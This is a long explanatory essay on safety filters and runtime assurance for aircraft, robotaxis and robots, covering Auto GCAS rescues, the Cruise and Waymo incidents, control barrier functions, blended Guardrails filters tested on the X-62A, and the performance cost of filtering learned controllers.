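In May 2016, a foreign student on a training flight over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit gave warnings, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At first the instructor couldn't tell whether the system or the student had pulled the aircraft out. According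 to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the two men found out after the mission from the recording of the pilot's display.

The student later said he woke up to the instructor's voice and saw the ground coming towards him. He pulled up at once, but Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system had already started the recovery.

### Preventing collisions comes third

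The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements. The first requirement was to do no harm. According to Shapiro, this meant the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot, or put either in danger. The second was not to interfere, so that pilots could still fly low, fight and keep close formation.

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems odd for a safety system. It also makes statistical sense, because almost every flight has no crash to prevent, and on those flights the system could only do harm. A fault that caused one dangerous manoeuvre in a few thousand flights could easily kill more pilots than the system saves.

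Auto GCAS therefore does not start a recovery in many situations, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. It also does nothing if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit that could otherwise make the autopilot roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. The system has a normal mode and a "min" mode, which has smaller safety buffers for low flying and gives less protection.

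Because of these exceptions, which the designers documented, an evaluator can claim only that Auto GCAS protects an F-16 from hitting the ground in the conditions it was built for.

### The last second and a half

To satisfy the second requirement, the designers had to know when a recovery would start too early. They defined a quantity called time available, which is zero if the recovery starts so late that the aircraft would just scrape the ground, and increases as the recovery starts earlier.

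In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started an aggressive recovery when waiting any longer became uncomfortable. After every run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The designers used these results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds of available time. If an automatic recovery starts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance activation.

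At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted path must all fit within that margin. If the designers add a larger buffer to allow for a poor map, the system interrupts pilots who know what they are doing, so the requirements include a terrain map accurate enough to avoid this. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

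The study measured the comfort of people who knew they were diving at the ground and were ready to pull up, so 1.5 seconds is a sensible limit on interference. It does not show how large a margin the aircraft needs to avoid hitting the ground. The designers had to work that out separately, from the accuracy of the map and the prediction.

### Why one familiar manoeuvre

A computer could in principle work out the best escape for each situation. In a narrow valley, a turn might save an aircraft that could not climb over the ridge ahead. A harder pull would also help, since recovering from either of the dives above takes only about half as much height at 9 g as at 5 g. With more ways to escape, the monitor could wait longer before acting, and the envelope would contain more states.

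The designers of the F-16 system gave this up for a single manoeuvre that every pilot already knew. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre before anyone flies with it, and predicting its path takes less computing, which matters on older aircraft with little processing power to spare. Pilots also find it easier to understand and trust. They are trained to roll level and pull up, and this familiarity contributed to their good opinion of the system.

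The 2016 rescue suggests that a fixed manoeuvre also helps because the pilot can predict it at the one moment when he has to share the controls with a machine. Lockheed Martin describes how the student, once awake, added to the pull that the autopilot had begun. He had no time to find out what the aircraft was doing, but his trained reaction happened to match it. An optimal escape, such as a steep turn around a hill, could have kept the aircraft off the ground just as reliably, but the pilot could not have predicted it, and the same reaction might have worked against it.

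A single pull-up works for the F-16 partly because the aircraft climbs so well. Hobbs and colleagues report that experimental versions for small drones, less capable aircraft and cargo planes consider three or more manoeuvres. A heavily loaded transport may be unable to climb over a hill but still able to turn away from it, so too many states would fall outside the envelope of a single pull-up.

### Twelve aircraft saved

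Auto GCAS took decades to reach service. Shapiro writes that it was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the programme then stopped. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed the accident data behind the decision to stop it. He found that the data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate an accident rate. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of enemy fire or mechanical failure.

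The test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the system fails in no more than about one in 560 recoveries. That limit is far higher than one failure in a billion flight hours, but it is a rate per recovery rather than per flight hour, and the system is needed only after the pilot has already failed.

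The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Thuloweit puts the total at four by August 2016. Popular Science reports that the system also recovered two aircraft over Nevada, in January and July 2020, after their pilots passed out. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026) gives the most recent dated count, quoting Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as saying the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on an undated page, so the count may not have changed for some time.

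In 2016, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and it has already saved more. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two of its jets.

A count of saves does not show how often Auto GCAS fails, because it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes in which the system was off or could not act. Still, when an unconscious pilot's aircraft levels off by itself, there is little doubt that the system saved it. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of crashes of this type.

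For learned controllers, the record is good evidence that a simple verified manoeuvre can rescue a machine from a failing primary controller, whatever the reason for the failure. It is weaker evidence about how such a system performs when it activates often. That matters because a network trained to fly as low as possible could be a second and a half from the ground on every flight, while human pilots get that close by accident.

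### When there are several manoeuvres to choose from

Collision with other aircraft is the second-largest cause of F-16 losses, accounting for about 24% of them, or one aircraft a year on average, according to AFRL. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), built to prevent these collisions, considers nine manoeuvres, so an aircraft is inside the envelope if at least one of them would work. Hobbs and colleagues report that a common rule for systems of this type is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and start it just before it would be too late. This keeps nuisance activations low, but the pilot no longer knows in advance what the aircraft will do.

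A ground-collision avoidance system needs only a map because terrain doesn't move, but when two aircraft are on a collision course, the other aircraft may also be about to manoeuvre. If each has nine options, there are 81 combinations, some of which bring the aircraft together. They need to exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes quickly enough to choose compatible escapes.

The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. AFRL showed in 2017 flight tests that the system was suitable for operational use, but the data link used in those tests was not, for technical and logistical reasons. Before further tests on the F-35, planned for summer 2022, AFRL expected the same problem with that aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, calls Auto ICAS the first fully automatic system to prevent both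 kinds of collision. By then, the simpler ground system had been in service for a decade.

The two dangers need a combined solution because backups that each work against one danger can conflict. Suppose an aircraft is flying low with another one just above it, on a converging course. The ground system's test passes because the aircraft can still pull up, and the air system's test passes because it can still dive. But pulling up leads into the other aircraft, and diving leads into the ground. Auto ICAS avoids this by removing any manoeuvre that would hit the ground before it chooses how to avoid the other aircraft. To guarantee safety, it also has to act while at least one manoeuvre can still avoid both.

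Hobbs and colleagues compare this with a modular design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture. Each danger has its own monitor and backup, and a central component selects the backup for the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify each module separately and add new ones quickly, but the central component becomes much harder to verify. The aircraft may also break a less important rule on purpose. For example, if it is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary on a map, it may pull up first and cross the boundary as a result.

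An integrated system could start turning earlier to leave room for both, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration adds greatly to cost and development time. With the modular design, an evaluator has to know which rules take priority. Listing the geofence among the limits that the aircraft will never cross would be misleading, because the aircraft may cross it when something worse is about to happen.

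### When pulling over is the danger

Neither stopping nor moving out of the way is a safe backup for a driverless taxi in every situation. A stopped car is an obstacle in city traffic, and a car that moves out of the way may hit something.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

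Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door, but it is about the worst thing the car could do with a person underneath it. The car carried out the fallback manoeuvre as designed, but choosing the right fallback depended on a correct description of the crash. Auto GCAS can stand down when its own checks reveal a failed subsystem, but there is no such warning when a wrong description passes every check.

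California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated the software to keep them stationary after crashes of this type. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Hundreds of cars waiting for permission

Keeping a car stationary also has problems. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials had documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic before August 2023, when Waymo, the largest operator in the city, won approval for its commercial service. Emergency crews warned at the time that stalled cars could delay them.

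On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross. The stop is then a latched backup, because the car waits until the worker answers.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

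Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. These cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and in over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. Waymo says ordinary congestion accounts for some of these stops. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

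The effects were still serious. According to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), which summarised a hearing held the following March, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

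Waiting for a remote worker failed here because every car needed the same small group of people at the same time, though it is a reasonable backup for one car on an ordinary day. When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue keeps growing, and there is no upper limit on how long a car will wait. A safety case based on one car at a time will miss this. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Mexico Business News that thousands of robotaxis stopping at once would be a problem, even though stopping when uncertain is a normal design. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could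 block emergency services during an earthquake or a large fire.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Waymo said it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was young. At the hearing, it also described more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. It would not disclose how many cars there are for each remote worker, or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency the system could now handle.

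The main remedy is to use the backup less often. A car that knows about the power cut relies less on a person, which shortens the queue but makes the car more dependent on its own driving software, the primary controller. This remedy also deals only with power cuts. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they were not prepared to handle. Several stalled in flooded San Francisco streets in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

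On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco left dozens of Waymo cars stranded. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed a tow. An electric car's computers drain its battery even when it is stationary, so, like the hovering spacecraft, it can't wait indefinitely.

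## Filters that change a command instead of replacing it

A backup controller doesn't take the primary controller's goal into account, which is why the car braked fully even when coasting would have been safe. Abate and Coogan note that engineers typically design backup controllers without considering performance, so each switch gives up more performance than safety requires. The switch also jolts the machine and anyone in it.

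Newer filters aim to keep the actual command as close as possible to the requested one while meeting the safety rules. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe this aim, list the arrival of such smooth filters among the reasons runtime assurance has spread. These filters suit machines that have to operate near a safety limit for long periods. For example, an aircraft patrolling the border of a closed airspace can't do its job if it turns back whenever it gets close to that border.

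### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The filters build on a safety margin like the one for the car and the wall, h = −2x₁ − x₂². A switching monitor only checks that h will not be negative at the end of the cycle. A control barrier function comes with a stricter rule, which applies everywhere in the envelope:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and the rate parameter α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The car may use up a large margin quickly but a small one only slowly, and at zero it may not reduce the margin any further. A margin that starts at h₀ therefore stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which shrinks over time but never reaches zero.

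A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, at least one command within the machine's limits satisfies the rule. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this definition and uses the same car as an example.

In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem. Among the commands that the machine can carry out and the rule permits, it picks the one closest to the request:

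minimise (u − u_req)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The filter chooses the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the request, so a request that already satisfies the rule passes unchanged. For a machine with several inputs, the filter measures closeness by adding up the squared differences between the requested and chosen inputs. For most machines the rule is linear in the command, so standard software can solve this problem quickly.

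### The car again

Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, and the primary controller requests full throttle, an acceleration of 1. The margin is 16 − 9 = 7. It changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u), so the rule becomes −6(1 + u) ≥ −7α, and the highest permitted acceleration is 7α/6 − 1. With α = 1, this is about 0.17, and the filter cuts the request from 1 to 0.17. With α = 2, the limit is 1.33, which is above the car's maximum of 1, so the request passes unchanged.

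A larger α makes the filter's corrections later and harsher. Suppose the car starts from rest 8 metres from a wall and the primary controller keeps requesting full throttle. With α = 1, the filter starts to correct the command when the car is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. With α = 2, it waits until the car is 5.2 metres away and moving at 2.37 metres per second. A switching monitor does nothing until the car is about 4 metres away and moving at 2.83 metres per second, and then it needs full braking. In the mathematical model, the car is safe in all three cases. On a real road, correcting earlier leaves more time to compensate for errors in the model.

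Near the wall, the filtered car slows gradually instead of alternating between throttle and brake as the switching car did. With α = 1, its speed in metres per second roughly equals its remaining distance in metres, so it moves at about 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the wall.

Abate and Coogan extend the rule to disturbances by requiring it to hold for every disturbance within the assumed limits. If those limits form a box, the filter only has to check the corners. If the slope can add or remove 0.1 metres per second squared, the guaranteed braking is 0.9 and the margin shrinks from 7 to 5.4. With α = 1, the highest permitted acceleration then falls from 0.17 to −0.1, so the car has to brake gently in a state where it could speed up on level ground.

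### Finding a function that qualifies

The distance to the wall would not work as h, because it changes at a rate equal to the speed, and no command can change the speed instantly. The rule would limit the speed without specifying how the filter should change the command.

A formula that overstates the strength of the brakes also fails. If the designer assumed brakes twice as strong as the real ones, the rule would at some point require a deceleration of 2 from a car that can manage only 1. No permitted command would satisfy the rule, so the optimization would have no solution when the car most needed one. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a function qualifies, especially for nonlinear machines with tight limits on their commands.

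One remedy is to simulate the backup manoeuvre, as in the switching designs, and apply the rule at a series of points along the simulated path. If the designer chooses suitable rate parameters, the backup's own command always satisfies the rules, so the optimization always has a solution. This adds computing time because the filter has to work out how a small change in the present state would alter the whole path. For a machine with n state variables, that means solving n + n² equations in every cycle. Van Wijk and colleagues count 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables. They add that certification rules may exclude methods that solve a large optimization problem in flight.

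### Mixing the two commands

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the optimization. Their filter, called Guardrails, sends the machine a weighted average of the requested command and the backup's command:

u = (1 − λ) u_req + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βm)

Here m is the smallest margin that the filter finds when it simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state, and β is a positive number that sets how close to the boundary the backup starts to noticeably affect the command. Far inside the envelope, λ is almost 0 and the primary controller has almost full control. At the boundary, m is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

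The guarantee follows from that last property. The system can't leave the safe set without first reaching its boundary, where the machine carries out only the backup's command, which keeps the system inside. Apart from some smoothness conditions, the proof assumes nothing about the requested command. Averaging two commands that the machine can carry out normally gives another that it can carry out.

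The table shows the command each filter sends when the car is 8 metres from the wall and the primary controller requests full throttle. For the blend, m is the distance in metres that would remain after full braking.

| Speed (m/s) | Switching | Barrier, α = 1 | Barrier, α = 2 | Blend, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 3.5 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 3.9 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.35 |
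| 4.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The weight depends only on the margin, so the filter applies some of the backup's command even when the requested command is harmless. Blending can also make the vehicle oscillate. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated the car with a backup that always accelerates away from the wall, and the car moved back and forth in front of it. With β = 1, the two commands cancelled 69 centimetres from the wall, but the car arrived too fast to stop there. It stopped almost touching the wall, backed off to about 1.6 metres and came forward again. In a second simulation, an aircraft under a blended filter rolled from side to side as it flew along a geofence.

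To fix this, they compute the weight instead of setting its formula in advance. The filter uses the smallest weight that satisfies the barrier rule along the simulated path. For the car at 8 metres and 3 metres per second, with α = 1, that weight is about 0.42, which gives nearly the same acceleration as the full optimization. Both oscillations disappeared, and the aircraft filter solved 24 equations instead of 72.

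An earlier comparison, by Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, found the opposite. They simulated an inverted pendulum under both kinds of filter. When they tuned both to let the pendulum approach its limit quickly, the optimization filter oscillated and the blend did not. They attributed the oscillation to numerical instability in the optimization, but still preferred that filter for moving quickly along a boundary, where a blend leaves the primary controller little control. A smooth formula evidently does not guarantee smooth motion, so an evaluator would have to test each filter with the settings it will use.

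### A fighter pilot told to break the limits

The most demanding test of a blended filter took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to install Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing new control software. They believe no one had used a controller based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. The aircraft made five flights and completed 14 test points, which are planned trials under set conditions.

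The backup was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. The engineers tuned it in simulation and from pilots' feedback on how it felt. The filter enforced three kinds of limit, alone and in combination. The load on the pilot had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, the altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the position on one side of a geofence. The pilot had instructions to try to break these limits.

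In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When he turned away from a limit, he quickly regained control. In the geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards it without crossing it. The longest trial lasted ten minutes and combined all three limits. In another combined trial, the pilot pulled up hard at the altitude floor while the filter was holding the aircraft away from the fence. The filter allowed the pull-up but capped the commanded load at 4 g.

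The altitude and position limits held throughout, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails cut off the load command at 0.2 and 4 g, on the assumption that the aircraft's response would approach the commanded value without overshooting. The real control surfaces and actuators behave in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues count these trials as successes and say that a stricter limit on the command or a better actuator model would remove the overshoots. A fraction of a g hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but if the limit had been the load at which a wing breaks, the designers would have needed that extra margin before the flight.

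The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor. λ rose as the aircraft sank, so the backup pushed it up, and then λ fell as it climbed, which let the pilot push it down again. A steeper weight would reduce the bouncing but take away more of the pilot's control near the limit, which Singletary and colleagues had made a high priority. They also found that the filter became active relatively far above the floor, which a pilot who needed to fly low would consider a nuisance activation.

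The proof applies to a simplified model of the F-16, which treats the aircraft as a point with eight state variables, ignores wind, and assumes that the nose always points exactly in the direction of travel. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier successes with similarly simple models on drones and walking robots. The flights support using such a model for these manoeuvres, but they are a small sample. If the 14 test points were independent trials, 14 successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. The floor was also virtual and thousands of feet above the ground, so a breach would have harmed nobody. Singletary heads 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots.

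*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the filter as a supervisor for both human and AI pilots, but a human flew every test. The flights are good evidence that the filter can keep an aircraft within its limits when a human pilot is trying to break them, but they do not show that it can do the same with a learned controller. Although the proof covers both cases equally, the simplified model may be less accurate when a network is flying. A network can change its commands many times a second, faster than a person moving a stick, and training could favour a pattern that excites the motions the model leaves out.

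### From 104 kilometres per hour to a standstill

Before the F-16, Singletary and colleagues tried a blended filter on a four-rotor racing drone. The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller and made 400 decisions a second, each taking about a third of a millisecond. A human pilot flew the drone towards a virtual wall at up to 104 kilometres per hour. The filter began to brake 15 metres from the wall and stopped the drone 1.7 metres short of it while the pilot was still trying to get through. That is an average deceleration of just over 3 g, and the drone tilted to nearly 90 degrees to slow down that quickly.

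In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until it reached 60 kilometres per hour, and the filter brought it to a stop 1.8 metres above the ground. Of these tests, this one is closest to the case of the unconscious F-16 pilot, because there was no useful command to blend with. The team flew many more tests and plotted four other flights. In each of those four, the drone met a barrier two to four times and never crossed it.

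Two adjustments made the method practical. A single value of β didn't suit both fast and slow flight, so the team divided the margin by the speed towards the wall. They also made the backup move the drone away from the wall, because if the drone had only stopped there, λ would have stayed close to 1 and the pilot would have been stuck.

### Programs written by strangers

The Robotarium is a laboratory at Georgia Tech where anyone can run experiments on a group of small wheeled robots over the internet. Users' programs serve as the primary controllers, and the staff can't verify each one. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a filter that provably prevents collisions and changes the users' commands as little as possible. According to THE Journal's *New Facility Enables Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms* (2017), some users programmed collisions on purpose, and the team solved the problem with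 a virtual barrier around each robot. More than 100 research groups had used a small version of the laboratory by then.

A later paper, also titled *The Robotarium*, reports that users submitted 3,402 experiments over a year of autonomous operation, and 0.76% of them (about 26) failed in a way that a person had to fix. The figure covers failures of the whole facility, so it is not a collision rate, but it shows how well the filter and the rest of the facility worked together in daily use.

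This is better evidence than the F-16 flights that a filter doesn't need to know anything about the controller it supervises, because the programs came from many people with different purposes and the laboratory ran them without first checking how they worked. But the conditions were much easier. A small wheeled robot can stop almost at once, so its envelope is nearly the same as its constraint set.

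### Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms

A walking robot has far more state variables than a drone, and it can't stop safely in the middle of a step. Several groups have still put filters on walking robots since 2025, often using a neural network instead of a formula to calculate the margin.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports tests on the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The primary controller only walked towards the far side of a 25-centimetre gap, and the filter changed its commands so that the robot jumped across, landed safely and stayed safe afterwards. In 1,000 simulated runs per filter, with forces of up to 30 newtons pushing the robot in the worst directions, a filter that only avoided falls rarely completed the jump. One that also aimed for the far side often got there but could fall on landing. The full filter succeeded significantly more often than either, and the real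 robot repeated the behaviour.

*FAITH* (2026) demonstrates another filter with a learned margin on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot has 29 joints and scans its surroundings with a laser ten times a second. When somebody pushed it lightly, it recovered its balance without touching the boxes around it. If no command seems safe, the filter picks one that should minimize the worst harm. *FAITH* describes the hardware demonstrations as qualitative, reports no failure statistics for them, and claims no formal guarantee because training errors affect the learned margin.

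For arms, *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps closer to the original mathematics. Its filter calculates safe movements using a simple model of the robot's geometry and is meant to keep the full robot safe too. The experiments on TOCABI, a 33-joint humanoid, include limiting where both hands may go during tai chi movements and avoiding obstacles while a person controls the robot remotely.

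In *CBF-RL* (2025), a filter corrects the network's commands during training, and the developers remove it once the network has learned to act safely. The network then controls a humanoid robot as it climbs stairs, with no filter running. *CBF-RL* argues that a network that always has a filter may never learn the limits itself. Removing the filter saves computing time, but it also removes the component that an evaluator could verify, so the evaluator has to go back to testing the network.

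These robots are a closer example than the F-16 of a learned controller under supervision. In the Go2 and G1 tests, however, the part that the proof was supposed to depend on is itself a trained network, as it was in the learned switching rules. The demonstrations show that filters can act fast enough on complicated bodies, but they don't provide a failure rate for the real machines.

### Is a blended command harder to forecast?

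Filters that switch, optimize or blend can all keep a system's behaviour within the same bounds if their assumptions hold. The type of filter can still affect how well people can forecast that behaviour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines a robot's motion as predictable if someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate it. The paper proposes measuring this by how probable the robot's actual path was, step by step, under a model of what people expect.

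By that standard, a fixed manoeuvre such as the F-16's roll and pull-up has a clear advantage once it has started. An observer forecasting a blended path also needs to know what the primary controller will request at each moment, how large the margin is and how the designers set the weight. The bouncing near the altitude floor came from the conflict between the pilot's plan and the backup manoeuvre, neither of which included it. The Go2's jump is a more extreme case, because someone who knew only the walking controller would have expected the robot to walk into the gap.

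The person at the controls is in a better position, because he knows what he is requesting. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of filter with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. One group drove for ten minutes with a switching filter, which took over completely at the last moment, another with a smooth filter, which made the smallest sufficient correction, and the rest without help. The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the driver's commands was about 40% smaller. Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control and more satisfied than those with the switching filter.

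Oh and colleagues also tested different settings of the filter's rate parameter, using a trained racing network in place of the human drivers. This parameter sets the fraction of its margin that the car must keep from each step to the next, and they tried ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. At higher fractions the ride was smoother, but the filter changed the network's commands more. They judged 0.7 the best compromise and used it in the study.

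The evidence on predictability is weak. Drivers rated the switching filter as significantly less predictable than no assistance, but the comparison group was rating an assistant that never did anything. Each driver answered one positive and one negative question about predictability, and the two answers hardly agreed, with a consistency score of 0.175 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The study therefore gives much better evidence of how drivers felt than of whether they could tell what the car would do next.

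Unlike the driver, a bystander or a certifier does not know what was requested, and has little hope of guessing it when the primary controller is learned. For them, a blended command is probably harder to predict than a fixed manoeuvre, although the change in motion is gentler and gives them more time to react. Designers can shrink the zone where this matters by raising β. With β = 1, the backup has more than 5% of the control whenever the car's remaining margin is under 3 metres, while with β = 10 that distance is 30 centimetres. Outside the zone, the car does almost exactly what the primary controller requests, but inside the narrower zone the braking comes on nearly as suddenly as with a switch.

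## What a learned controller loses inside the envelope

A safety filter limits what a controller can do, so it can lower the controller's score on its task. Part of the loss comes from the safety rule itself, because the fastest way to do a task is often unsafe. The envelope causes any further loss, which can be measured by comparing the best score possible inside the envelope with the score of the best safe policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a command to every state, such as the function a trained network computes, and it is safe if it never breaks the safety rule.

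Suppose the car starts from rest 8 metres from the wall and can accelerate and brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. If it never brakes, it hits the wall in 4 seconds. If it has to stop at the wall, the fastest trip is full throttle for 4 metres and full braking for the other 4, which takes 5.66 seconds. A designer who trusts only half the braking force makes the car start braking after 2.67 metres, and the trip takes 6.93 seconds. The safety rule therefore adds 1.66 seconds. The envelope adds another 1.27, so the trip takes 22% longer than the fastest safe one. On a road so wet that the brakes have only half their force, 6.93 seconds is the fastest safe time, and the same envelope adds no delay.

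The type of filter also affects how much performance is lost. A barrier filter keeps the safety margin above zero, so the car gets closer to the wall but never reaches it. With a rate parameter of 1 and a filter that assumes full braking is available, a car whose controller keeps requesting full throttle takes about 8 seconds to get within a centimetre of the wall, compared with 5.5 seconds under the best safe policy.

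Developers often report how much of the time the primary controller was in charge, which is easier to measure but can be misleading. Miller and colleagues' cruise-control rule used the primary controller 65.3% of the time. They trained a second rule to keep the following car near its proper place behind the leader, and it used the primary controller only 5.6% of the time. For this second rule, the backup was a smooth controller and the primary controller could only accelerate fully or brake fully, so the backup was probably better at this task.

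The loss also depends on where the envelope is too small. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an overly cautious filter does the most harm in states that lead to high scores. Its method therefore trains the filter more heavily on starting states taken from high-scoring runs.

### Shielding

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so the network has to try bad commands to learn that they are bad. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real aircraft.

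One answer is to run the filter during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, calls such a filter a shield. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm builds the shield from those rules and a simplified model of the environment. In most tests, the shield also improved learning. The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.

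### Adding a filter after training

Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets a designer avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety, because the primary controller can pursue performance while the filter handles safety. But Miller and colleagues note that a network given its filter only after training is not guaranteed to achieve the best possible score.

The most detailed measurements come from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 networks on three simulated tasks, using two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The other two were to dock a spacecraft with another craft, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more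 than 0.2 metres per second. In these two tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer. They trained ten networks for each set-up, with different random seeds, and tested each one 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. SAC rarely learned to dock, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, so the docking figures below are for PPO.

Adding a filter to a finished network could help, make no difference or make it dock far less often. Networks trained for the two-dimensional task with no filter and no penalty for speeding docked in 27% of runs on their own, and in 73% with a switching filter that simulated its backup. Networks trained with a speeding penalty docked in 68% of runs on their own and 67% with a switching filter that used a stored safe region. In three dimensions, similar networks docked in 80% of runs on their own but only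 3% with a barrier filter that simulated its backup and intervened at every step of every run. Networks trained with that barrier filter also docked in only 3% of runs, so training with a filter does not help if the filter is bad enough.

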